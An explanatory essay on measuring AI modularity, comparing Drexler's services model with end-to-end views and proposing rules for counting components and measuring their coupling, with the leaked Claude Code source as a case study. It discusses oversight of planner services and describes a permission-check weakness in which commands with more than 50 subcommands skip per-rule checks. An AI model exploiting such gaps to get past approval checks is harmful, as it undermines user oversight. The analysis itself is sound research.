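# Are AI systems becoming more modular? How to count their parts, read the trend and use the answer

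## What is being asked, and the predictions it would test

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules, which are groups of elements connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the system. It is an open question whether the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain more or fewer parts that people can identify and understand than they did some years ago. Some researchers expect advanced AI to consist of many specialised programs that pass work to one another over channels that people can inspect. Others expect large single systems in which nobody can find such divisions. A count of parts, repeated each year under the same rules, would be evidence about which group is right.

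The parts in question are components, which a person can name, separate from the rest of an AI system and give a function. Examples are a search engine that a chatbot uses and a program that turns speech into text for another program to translate. A system can have many components but few legible ones. A component is legible if a qualified person can use its documentation, inputs and outputs to state and check what it does and how it fails.

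Having many parts is not enough to make a system modular. Ten programs that all break when one is changed are less modular than three that can each be changed without breaking the others. Coupling is the engineering term for how much a change in one component alters what the others do. An interface is the channel through which one component passes information to another.

### Nearly decomposable systems

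Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI programs, gave the classic account of such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that firms, cells, molecules and books are all made of parts that have parts of their own, and that the links within a part are generally stronger than the links between parts. Two employees in the same department, for example, deal with each other more than two employees in different departments do. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the links between its parts are weak but not negligible. In a later commentary, *The Architect of Complexity*, Levin lists modularity with complexity, hierarchy and near-decomposability as the ideas that the essay combines.

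Simon's own example was an office building. Its outside walls insulate it perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that leak heat divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

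Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If the two cubicles share no wall, r_ij is zero. If they share a partition inside one room, it is large, and if the wall of a room separates them, it is small but above zero. In a square table of these numbers, with cubicles of the same room next to each other, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small bound, ε. The smaller the ε an analyst requires, the fewer systems qualify.

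Two results follow for any system with such a table. In the short run, each block behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each block depends on the others only in an aggregate way, just as a room is affected by the average temperature next door but not by how temperatures vary among the cubicles there. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. The practical reason to care about modularity is that it lets a person understand a large system without following every element.

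Simon also wrote that if important systems exist that are complex but lack this layered structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because working out their behaviour would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. This difficulty also affects counts of AI components, since a low count may mean either that a system has few parts or that it has parts nobody has found yet.

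The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the essay, thought Simon a little optimistic. He objected that links cutting across the parts of a complex system are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. The objection matters for software because one wrong character passed between two programs can ruin everything the second one does, whereas in the building a small r_ij always means a small flow of heat. Having few links, or links that carry little, is therefore weak evidence that parts are independent until someone changes one part and checks whether the others are affected.

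### Three levels at which to count

AI systems have parts at three levels, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

The deployed product is everything that runs when a user makes a request. In a chatbot, ordinary code shows the page, turns the typed words into numbers and passes them to a model. The model returns its answer a word or a piece of a word at a time, and other ordinary code may check the result against a list of banned words before showing it. Other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator, may also run.

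The designed architecture is the layout that engineers choose for the model itself. Most current models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Engineers decide how many layers there are and which ones feed which, but training sets the weights. The training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error of its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A system is end-to-end when a single network learns the whole path from raw input to final output in this way, with no separately built stages in between.

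The learned structure is the pattern of dependence among the weights after training, which no engineer designed. A network with a uniform layout may learn to use one group of elements for arithmetic and another for grammar, or the same elements for both. Simon similarly proposed identifying the real groupings in a society by observing who interacts with whom, more than who lives near whom.

Modularity need not change in the same way at every level. The language model in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, made mistakes even in adding large numbers. In 2023 OpenAI let users connect ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, an existing program for calculation, which added a component to the product. But the language model could also translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, jobs for which developers had earlier built separate systems. At the level of designed architecture,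 one layout had replaced several. Neither change shows what happened to the learned structure, since the network might do these jobs in separate regions or throughout.

Simon's explanation of why parts arise also applies more to some levels than to others. He described two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies and loses only about five parts when he fails. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch and Tempus only one, but by Simon's rough arithmetic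 Tempus still takes about four thousand times as long.

Product teams work like Hora, building and testing a piece, then leaving it and coming back. Training, by contrast, adjusts all of a network's weights together and loses no progress because one region is unfinished. The parable is therefore a good reason to expect components in products, but a poor reason to expect modules inside trained networks.

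### The services model and the reply to it

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for a future in which AI consists of many parts in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that general intelligence could be a property of a large collection of AI services, and argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Machine translation is a service in this sense, no matter how much knowledge of the world it needs.

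One of the services develops new services. When no existing service covers a task, it trains a new system or combines existing ones. The services together can then take on any task, though no single service can, which is why the model is called Comprehensive AI Services.

Drexler's argument rests partly on the claim that most complex tasks involve several subtasks that interact little, so splitting them among separate services gains both efficiency and generality. In correspondence with Shah, he named organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning as competencies with few direct links between them. A table of the links between such skills would fall into blocks, as Simon's table does for cubicles. Drexler believed that the links are few because of the tasks themselves and would stay few whatever the limits of human minds.

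Drexler added that developers can reuse parts. A service that interprets images can work within many larger tasks, and its tested behaviour carries over. He therefore expected developers to build broad capabilities by combining focused competencies, and he thought structure arises when people put components together, not when they divide a unitary system.

The remaining support is that people can inspect services at their boundaries. Drexler accepted that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, produces opaque systems and may continue to. But he argued that services exchange information over defined channels, so a person who knows what went into a service can work out what information it could have, even without understanding its insides. Developers can also withhold information at the boundary, supply an ability from outside during training so that the service does not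 develop it itself, and monitor which other services it calls.

How much this improves safety was disputed from the start. In the discussion under Shah's post, the writer Wei Dai asked why someone could not connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and so create the dangerous general agent. A bounded planner told to find a cure for cancer might still produce a plan that is disastrous for people. Shah agreed it was unclear whether splitting the system in two solves any major problem, but thought the result markedly different from one opaque agent, because a supervisor can read the plan as it passes between the parts. This helps only if the supervisor can understand the plan.

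Shah disagreed outright with Drexler about the structure of future systems. He thought deep learning had shown that an end-to-end system, where one is possible, works better than a structured one. In his exchange with Drexler, he claimed that for any particular task, given enough compute (processing power), data and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent, modular collection of services. This claim is only about performance at the task, and Shah granted that the structured system will cope better with cases unlike those in its training.

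His strongest evidence was historical. Performance in computer vision, language processing and, more tentatively, robotics had jumped when developers replaced separate stages with end-to-end training. He also offered two analogies, which illustrate his view more than they support it. Academics who move between fields sometimes see what specialists miss, which suggests that skills from distant fields support each other. And psychologists have long tried to turn our knowledge of people into explicit theory, but our unspoken sense of other people is still far better.

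Drexler answered that the apparent simplicity of an integrated system is an illusion created by hiding the mechanism in an opaque box. Whatever joins skills together inside the box could also join separate services. Services could exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers with no plain meaning to a human reader, and developers could further train services together where they often cooperate. Shah replied that every such step makes the services more opaque and removes the safety advantages claimed for the model. He thought that tasks only look sparsely connected to limited human minds, but admitted that he did not know how to argue for this. Drexler's examples do not prove that tasks are naturally sparse in their connections either.

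Another commenter in the same thread suggested an experiment to test this. Two networks would be trained on unlike tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, with their inner layers connected. If processing for one task helps with the other, the connecting weights should become strong during training.

About two years later, Shah restated his position more carefully. Each task has a level of data, model capacity and compute above which the end-to-end approach outperforms the structured one on cases like those in training. Below that level, the structured approach typically does better. The level is higher for harder tasks. Since all three resources grow over time, he expected structured systems to perform the most complex tasks at any given moment, end-to-end systems to later replace them at those tasks, and people to meanwhile find still more complex tasks for new structured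 systems. He thought this pattern would hold up to human-level AI and a little past it, and made no prediction beyond that.

A commenter, jvmncs, asked why the choice had to be between two extremes, and gave the example of a language service used by text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation system. Each of these could send its errors back to the language service during training, improving it for all of them. Parts of the network would then learn end to end while the services kept their separate names and jobs. Shah broadly agreed, and saw opacity as the main drawback, because the representation the services share would become more specialised to their joint use and harder for people to interpret.

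Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, accepted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs would probably arrive well before any single superhuman system, but he doubted that they would stay separate. He argued that many complex tasks do not split into separable subtasks. Writing his own post, for example, required him to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how separate services would divide the work of understanding an idea.

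Ngo argued that an AI system will be very uncompetitive if people must specify, or even comprehend, what each module does and how it connects to the others, because we are not clever enough to know which cognitive structures work best. He did not argue that advanced AI will lack modules. He added that a looser standard for what counts as a service would make the term meaningless, since each lobe of the human brain could then be called one. He also expected services to merge, since people use most of the same faculties for most of what they do, and if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once. He summed up his doubts as a dilemma: more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

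### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report came out shortly before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2, and before it was clear how many tasks one model could handle. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, often by fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training on examples of the task. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, argued that foundation models had made part of the services picture out of date. The report had led him to imagine a new model for each task in the economy, with automation spreading slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this.

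Barnett made the point with invented prices. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For one task, both approaches cost the same. For 100 tasks, automating each one from scratch costs $100 trillion, while using the general model costs $999 billion + 100 × $1 billion, or about $1.1 trillion, which is roughly one ninetieth as much.

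The saving in the example depends on how little adaptation costs. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, the bill for 100 tasks would be $50.5 trillion, and the saving only about half. If adaptation is cheap, Barnett argued, automation could come in one large step rather than gradually, and few firms could afford to train the base models. Most important AI systems would be built from a handful of these, and faults in a base model might pass to every system built from it. He did not expect specialisation to disappear, because a general model costs more to run than a compact one adapted to a single job. A compact model can handle translation, for example, but perhaps not the work of a chief executive.

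Drexler accepted much of this in his own review of his report, also from 2023. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but found that one general technology could translate, converse, write code and search. He thought this weakened but did not refute his argument that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a collection of services. He also thought general agents were more directly within reach than he had supposed. But he held that the abstract model fitted well, because developers still adapted general models to particular roles through fine-tuning and instructions, and were surrounding language models with tools and other models. He expected the best general-purpose systems to use several models even for work that is mainly language, and the most versatile services to coordinate the others.

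Simon met a similar case in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so the table of flows between them is nearly decomposable. But consumption has strong links to most of the economy, and Simon had to loosen his definition to allow for it. A foundation model can occupy the same position in a product, where the tools around it may hardly affect each other but all depend on the model.

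### What each view predicts

None of these writers forecast a number of components, so the predictions here are inferences from their arguments. The predictions differ most clearly in two kinds of record. A fixed-task series counts the components in the best system for the same task each year. A frontier series counts the components in whichever system does the hardest tasks of its year.

| View | Fixed-task series | Frontier series | Evidence against it |
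|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | May fall to one where the task is narrow | Stays high or rises, with weak coupling | One integrated system displaces collections of services across many unlike tasks |
| Shah | Falls as compute, data and model size grow | Stays high, because harder tasks keep entering | Counts for given tasks hold steady through large growth in all three |
| Ngo | Falls, or holds while the parts become illegible | Legible components become a smaller share of the total | Parts that people specified keep winning at hard tasks |
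| Barnett | Falls towards one adapted model | Few base models, many adapted versions | Developers return to training a separate model for each task |

Drexler's entry for narrow tasks was part of his report from the beginning, not a later concession. He regarded end-to-end training as powerful but bounded in scope, and as compatible with the services model. A speech recogniser that shrinks from five stages to one network therefore fits that model, but one network that absorbs speech, chemistry and traffic planning would count against it.

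A high component count at the frontier in any single year favours neither Drexler nor Shah, since both expected structured systems to come first. Suppose each new hard task is first solved by a system of five components, and four years later by a single network. The fixed-task series would fall from five to one for every task, while the frontier series would stay at five. Both series are needed, because the frontier series alone would not show that older tasks were being integrated, and the fixed-task series alone would not show that new tasks still required several components.

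Whether Barnett's prediction holds can depend on how components are counted. A thousand adapted versions of one base model count as a thousand components under one rule and as one under another, and his critics raised much the same point about the many running copies of GPT-4. Joint training of the kind jvmncs described is even harder to detect, because the services keep their names and places in the diagram. Both series therefore stay flat while the coupling between the services rises with every round of training.

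## Deciding what counts as one component

A yearly count needs one rule for what a component is, and published definitions do not supply it. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition of modularity, only the shared idea that a modular thing can be broken down into smaller things. They distinguish modular data, which falls into groups, from modular tasks, which divide into subtasks, and modular models, whose architecture consists of identifiable parts. A task can have subtasks even if the software that performs it has no separate parts for them. For example, reading a printed word involves finding the letters and then naming them. Older text-reading software had a stage for each subtask, but one network can do both, so counting subtasks would give two components even for the single network.

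Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formal definition. A model f is modular if

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x)),

where x is the input, each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. This condition alone excludes nothing, because anyone can write any model in this form by calling the whole model m₁ and letting φ pass its output on unchanged. To get a number out of the formula, a counter must already know what may serve as an m.

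Definitions of compound AI systems, which use several interacting parts to do a task, come closer to a counting rule. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) defines such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of large language models, C is the set of other components and D is the design that connects them. Adding up the members of L and C would give a count, but C includes prompt engineering (ways of wording instructions to a model) and self-optimisation as well as search tools, and nobody can remove self-optimisation from a system as they can a search tool. The survey also covers only papers on systems that combine a language model with at least one external module, so it leaves out single models and cannot show whether compound systems are displacing them.

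A counter therefore has to fix the rules in advance, in four steps: draw the system's boundary, choose the unit, test each part for legibility, and compare the result with a second person's. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, is a good test case. It has two parts, a language model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the source code of version 2.1.88, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the same code with that of ten other agents. Both studies were possible only because Anthropic released the code by accident. A security researcher noticed on 31 March 2026 that the full source was in a public software package, and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude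 Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026).

### Drawing the boundary

Anyone counting a system's components should first record its version, the date and the settings. Claude Code gives its model three tools in its simplest mode and more than 40 in a full internal build, so the name "Claude Code" without the settings does not identify a single system.

There are three reasonable places to draw the boundary. The count could include only what the developer ships. This is easy to check, but the Claude Code package contains no language model, since the program calls one over the network, and a count that omits the model is not much use. The count could instead include everything that runs when a user makes a request. That is complete, but it includes the operating system, the network and the user's shell, which any other program on the same computer would also use. Or the count could include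 everything that helps produce the result and that the AI developer could choose. This takes some judgement, but it is the best of the three for comparing counts over time, because the total changes only when developers build their systems differently.

Under this last rule, a third-party search engine counts as one component, marked as external. It may contain several models, but the agent's developer can't see or replace them. The operating system does not count. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, is a borderline case because some agents rely on sandboxing built into the operating system. In that case, the person counting can include the agent's own code that decides when to apply the restrictions and leave out the part that belongs to the operating system.

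Liu and colleagues list the user and the execution environment among their seven main components. Including the user makes sense in a diagram of how requests flow, because the user approves actions, but a person is not part of an AI system.

Whole products can also sit inside other products. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open-source agent, can hand its work to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, and treats the three as interchangeable. If the count for OpenHands included the parts inside each of them, a user could change the total by dozens with one setting. A product that the outer system reaches through an interface should therefore count as one component of that system, and its own parts should be counted separately.

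### Choosing the unit

Separately trained models are the strictest unit. Each has its own weights, so two people counting them with access to the system will rarely disagree, and the count falls when one network replaces several. But the count leaves out the search tools, permission rules and memory files that make up most of an agent, so a bare chatbot and an elaborate agent built on one model would get the same number.

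Another option is to count parts that someone can replace separately. Replacing a module is one of six operations that Baldwin and Clark (1999) identified in modular engineering, according to Salatiello. The others are splitting a system, adding modules, excluding them, reusing them elsewhere and improving the common design rules. An advantage of this unit is that a person can test whether a part counts by replacing it and seeing whether the rest still works.

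Claude Code also shows where this gets difficult. It shortens long conversations in five stages to fit the amount of text the model can take in at once. An early stage, called snip, removes old messages and passes the amount of space freed to the last stage, called auto-compact, because the program's main counter would not reflect the saving. An engineer could replace snip, but only with something that keeps to the same interface. If the replacement left out this number, auto-compact would overestimate the length of the conversation and could summarise it needlessly.

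Another way is to count documented functions, which is often the only option for a closed product. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) uses a procedure that others could repeat. It derives the main subsystems of five agents from documentation and public discussions, without opening the source code, and then traces each subsystem to the files that implement it. To build a common reference design, it drops any component that appears in just one agent, such as OpenCode's database interface. That suits a reference design, but a count should include such components, or it will miss new kinds in the year they first appear.

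The weakness of counting documented functions is that the count depends on how the writer divides up the system. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats memory and context management (deciding what text the model receives) as one category because the two were closely intertwined in the systems it covers. Liu and colleagues instead list the stages that shorten the conversation separately from the memory files.

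Karl Ulrich, a scholar of product design, considered functions and parts together in *The Role of Product Architecture in the Manufacturing Firm* (1995). In his method, the analyst lists a product's functions and its parts, then links each function to every part that helps perform it. In a fully modular product, functions and parts match one to one, and changing one part does not require changing another.

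Three functions of Claude Code show how far a real system can be from a one-to-one match between functions and parts. The main model chooses the next action. Liu and colleagues describe seven layers of protection involved in deciding whether that action may go ahead. Shortening the conversation takes the five stages, the last of which calls the model to write a summary. None of the three functions has a part to itself, and the model serves two of them. Ulrich's method produces a map rather than a total, but someone counting parts can still report the number of functions, parts and one-to-one pairs, which for these three functions is zero pairs.

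For the two series, separately replaceable parts are the best main unit, because they are closest to what people mean by a component and the count depends least on who wrote the manual. The number of trained models belongs in a second column. When nobody outside the company can try a replacement, whoever is counting can count documented functions instead and mark those entries as weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues similarly grade their claims by whether they come from official documents, the code itself, or inference and community analysis.

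### A test of legibility that a second person can repeat

To test whether a part is legible, the person counting gives a qualified tester the part's documentation and 20 inputs chosen by someone else. Before seeing any results, the tester writes down what the part does, what it will return for each input, and what sign would show that it had failed. An engineer then runs the inputs and deliberately causes a failure, for example by disconnecting a search tool or giving the part a corrupted file. The part passes if the tester predicted at least 18 of the outputs and the predicted sign appeared. A second tester repeats the test without seeing the first tester's answers.

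The figures of 20 and 18 are only a convention. A tester with a true success rate of about 70% could still get 18 out of 20 predictions right, so a narrow pass calls for more inputs. The choice of inputs matters more than either number. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. If an automatic checker approved requests at the same rate, a tester who wrote "approve" every time would score about 93% without understanding the checker. Half the inputs should therefore be cases that the part ought to refuse.

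They should also include extreme cases. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids something always overrides a rule that allows it, even if the permission is more specific. If the settings forbid all shell commands but allow one that runs tests, a tester can predict that the program will block the tests. This part therefore looks legible for ordinary commands. But Liu and colleagues cite security researchers who found that when a command has more than 50 subcommands, the program makes a single general request for approval instead of checking each subcommand against the rules. A tester could not predict this exception from the stated principle. It exists because checking every subcommand had made the interface freeze.

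Other parts fail the test for different reasons. When auto-compact shortens a conversation, it leaves a summary that the user can read, so a bad summary is a visible failure. Another stage, context collapse, produces no output that users can see. An engineer with the logs might detect a fault there, but an outside auditor would have nothing to examine. The record should therefore include who tested the part and what access they had.

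The main model will usually fail as well. Its documentation can state that its job is to choose the next action, but a tester cannot reliably predict which action it will choose. A percentage of legible components would hide this failure because it gives a simple rule checker the same weight as the main model, so it is more useful to name the components that failed.

### Agreement between two counters

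The two analyses of Claude Code show that people can reach the same total while counting different things. Liu and colleagues list seven components: the user, interfaces, agent loop, permission system, tools, stored state and execution environment. Barbaste and colleagues also list seven: agent loop, connection to the language model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extensibility. Only the loop, the tools and the permission system clearly match, which is three of 11 distinct entries, or 27%. Stored state does not clearly match memory, because Barbaste and colleagues place session records outside their seven.

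A better way to compare counters is to merge their lists of candidates and have each of them mark every candidate as a component or not. Suppose two people, A and B, do this for 50 candidates (the numbers are invented):

| | B: component | B: not a component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: component | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| A: not a component | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Both report 30 components, yet they disagree about ten of the candidates. They agree on 40 out of 50, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Some of this would happen by chance. Each says yes to 60% of the candidates, so if they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both would say no to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The expected agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the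 two achieved:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

Kappa is 1 when two people agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. A value of 0.58 means the rules still leave a good deal to personal judgement, even though the totals are identical.

Kappa can also mislead when almost every candidate is a component. If A and B both say yes to 45 candidates, both say no to one, and each says yes alone to two, they agree on 92% of the list, but kappa is only 0.29 because chance alone would produce 89% agreement. Counters should publish the whole table with the statistic and record why they disagreed about each disputed candidate. Disagreements about the boundary or the unit require a clearer rule, which both people then apply to the whole list again, while disagreements about legibility require more test inputs.

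### One agent, many totals

The table below gives totals for Claude Code under different counting rules. It adds one source, *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), which describes harnesses such as Claude Code as a model surrounded by five parts.

| What the counter includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 1 to 4 |
| The model and its surrounding parts, after *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* | 6 |
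| Main components, after Liu and colleagues | 7, or 5 without the user and the execution environment |
| Subsystems, after Barbaste and colleagues | 7 |
| Named subsystems in the more detailed diagram of Liu and colleagues | 21 |
| Parts with an off switch or a substitute | 26 to 30 |
| Built-in tools | 19 to 54 |
| Named subsystems, with each built-in tool listed separately | 39 to 74 |

Source code cannot show how many trained models the system uses. Liu and colleagues describe a main model, a fallback for when it fails, a classifier that judges whether an action is safe, and an early check on shell commands. These might use four sets of weights or one model with different instructions. Liu and colleagues don't list the main model separately among their seven components or 21 subsystems. It appears only as something that the agent loop calls.

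The range of 26 to 30 is a count of the parts in Liu and colleagues' description that someone can switch off or exchange. The main model, 19 tools that are always included, the safety classifier, the shell sandbox and four of the five stages that shorten conversations add up to 26. Someone else could reasonably include the four interfaces, since each can drive the agent without the others, and get 30.

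Even the number of tools is unsettled, although both teams worked from the same leak. Liu and colleagues found 42 tool folders and a list of up to 54 tools, 35 of which depend on settings and the type of user. Barbaste and colleagues report 43 tools. Some builds leave out two search tools because the program has equivalent functions built in, which lowers the count by two without reducing what the agent can do.

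Tool counts are also hard to compare across agents. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, has one tool, which runs shell commands. A model can use that tool to search, read and edit files, while Claude Code has separate tools for those jobs. Counting the seven subsystems of Barbaste and colleagues, by contrast, gives almost every system the same number. They find all seven in Mini-SWE-Agent, treating its lack of sub-agents as the smallest possible form of coordination, and all seven in programs thousands of times as long. Their subsystems are useful for describing agents, but counting them cannot reveal a trend.

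None of these totals is the true one. The spread from 1 to 74 is far larger than any change a yearly series is likely to show, so a rise from seven components one year to 21 the next could come entirely from a change in the counting rule.

### How counts go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count copies as parts. Claude Code has up to six built-in types of sub-agent, to which the main agent can delegate work such as exploring code or running tests. They have different instructions, tools and permissions, but all run the same loop. Unless they use different models, the only component they add is the code that starts them, however many run at once. Fine-tuned versions of a base model are harder to judge, because their weights differ. Two such versions count as two components if one product uses them for different jobs and the developer can replace one without changing the other. Versions in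 other companies' products are outside the system's boundary.

Counters can also mistake names for parts. Marketing makes this especially likely, because a company may give one function several names or announce a feature that only repackages old ones. Source code has the same problem. In Claude Code, "Task" is an old name for the tool now called "Agent". The interactive version bypasses a class called QueryEngine, although the name suggests the centre of the program. Plugins are mainly a way to package and distribute other extensions. One of the seven layers of protection is a policy of not restoring old permissions when a user resumes a session, which is sound but isn't something that anyone could take out and replace. The counter should trace every name to something that runs, and count that thing once.

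When counting parts over time, the most serious error is to split a part further because its documentation has improved. Rombaut, in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), began with nine categories for analysing coding agents and ended with 12, largely because two subordinate properties turned out to need their own categories. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents the same 12 in three layers, and Barbaste and colleagues fit them into five of their seven subsystems. The software was the same throughout. If one analyst had used nine categories one year and another had used 12 the next, the agents would have seemed to gain three parts.

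To prevent this, researchers can fix the level of detail in the first year and split a part later only if someone can replace each half separately. When better documentation reveals a division that already existed, they should recount the earlier versions too. This requires access to both old and new versions. For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues still had to use the March source in July 2026, when the version on sale was already 2.1.206. Open-source agents such as OpenHands are therefore better suited to a long series of counts, even if fewer people use them.

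## Measuring how far components depend on each other

A count of components doesn't measure how much they depend on each other, and programs with similar counts can differ widely in this. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, traced which files depended on which in two accounting programs. The open-source GnuCash had 466 source files, and the commercial MyBooks had 471. A change to one file could affect, on average, 7.7% of the files in GnuCash but 47.1% of those in MyBooks.

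### The design structure matrix

These percentages come from a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each part. The analyst puts a 1 in the row of part A and the column of part B if A depends on B, meaning that a change to B may force a change to A. Dependence can run in only one direction. For example, an agent that calls a calculator depends on the calculator, which need not depend on the agent.

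For ordinary source code, a program can fill in the table by finding every place where one file calls a function in another. Other systems need more work by hand, which can be useful in itself. *Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (2026), which applies the method to linked computer models for fusion design, reports that drawing up the table forces people to define the interfaces between models strictly. The table also reveals loops, in which a model's output affects its own input through other models.

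Direct links are only part of the dependence. If A depends on C and C depends on E, a change to E may reach A. To find such paths, the analyst multiplies the matrix M by itself. A positive entry in M² marks a path of two steps, one in M³ a path of three steps, and so on. The analyst then adds up all these powers, includes M⁰ so that every part depends on itself, and replaces every positive number with 1. The result is the visibility matrix, V. For a system of N parts,

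propagation cost = (number of 1s in V) / N².

*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) describes this as the fraction of the system that a change to a randomly chosen part could affect.

### Six parts in three designs

Suppose a planner calls five tools, and none of the tools depends on anything else. The planner's row has six filled cells, because the planner depends on itself and every tool. Each tool's row has one, for the tool itself. In total, 11 of the 36 cells are filled, or 31%.

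If the six parts form a chain, in which each part after the first depends on the one before it, 21 of the 36 cells are filled, or 58%. Six are filled because each part depends on itself. The other 15 represent five direct links, four paths of two steps, three of three steps, two of four steps and one of five steps.

In the third design, five programs read from and write to one shared memory, which is the sixth part. Each program depends on the memory it reads, and the memory's contents depend on what all five programs write. Any program can therefore affect any other in two steps, and all 36 cells are filled.

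| Design | Direct links | Filled cells | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and five independent tools | 5 | 11 of 36 | 31% |
| Chain | 5 | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| Five programs and a shared memory | 10 | 36 of 36 | 100% |

The planner design and the chain have equal numbers of parts and links, so they differ only in how those links are arranged. The arrangement also matters in real software. MacCormack and colleagues found direct links between 1.6% of file pairs in the spreadsheet program Gnumeric and 1.4% in its commercial counterpart, StarCalc. Yet the propagation cost was 23.6% for Gnumeric and 54.3% for StarCalc.

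The planner's low score depends on what the analyst counts as a dependency. The tools are independent of the planner in that nobody has to rewrite them when it changes. But in a running agent, the planner writes the requests that the tools answer, and it may use a search result to decide what to ask the calculator. If the analyst counts these effects too, every tool depends on the planner and, through it, on every other tool. The propagation cost then rises from 31% to 100% for the same system. Baldwin and colleagues define dependencies as links that the analyst believes may pass on change, which allows both readings. Anyone who publishes a figure for an AI product should therefore state which reading they used. For a yearly series, it is better to count only design changes, because almost any agent that runs in a loop would score close to 100% if changes in behaviour counted too.

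Size also affects the result. A system of N parts, one planner and N − 1 independent tools, has a propagation cost of (2N − 1)/N². This is 31% with five tools but only 10% with 19, even though the tools are no more independent than before. MacCormack and colleagues note that propagation cost stayed level or fell as systems grew in every body of code they had analysed. An agent that gained tools each year could therefore seem to become more modular even if its parts were connected in the same way. Multiplying propagation cost by N corrects for this by giving the average number of parts that a change can reach, including the changed part. For the planner design, this number is 1.8 with five tools and just under 2 with 19.

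### Mozilla and Linux

The best-known use of the method is MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin's *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), which compares the Mozilla web browser with the Linux operating system. Linux came from an open-source community, while Mozilla began as a commercial product of Netscape. The researchers found that Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla, but less modular than a later version that Mozilla's developers had redesigned to be more modular.

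The same team, Baldwin and colleagues, later found that 561 files in an early version of Mozilla, 33% of the total, formed a single group in which every file depended on every other, directly or indirectly. Another 448 files depended on this group, and the group depended on a further 225. A change to any of the 561 or the 225 could therefore reach at least 561 + 448 = 1,009 files. Since the browser had just under 1,700 files, its propagation cost was at least 28%.

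MacCormack and colleagues calculated 7.2% for each of two versions of Linux. The figures were much higher for two operating systems that came from companies, at 22.6% for Solaris and 24.8% for XNU. XNU was about the same size as the version of Linux they compared it with. The Linux and Mozilla figures are not exactly comparable, because the work on Mozilla counted more kinds of link between files.

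A measure of coupling based only on direct links would not have revealed Mozilla's large group of mutually dependent files. On one standard measure of this kind, Mozilla scored 5.39, close to the 4.86 of a large commercial program, even though the largest such group in the commercial program made up only 3.5% of it.

### Replacing one part

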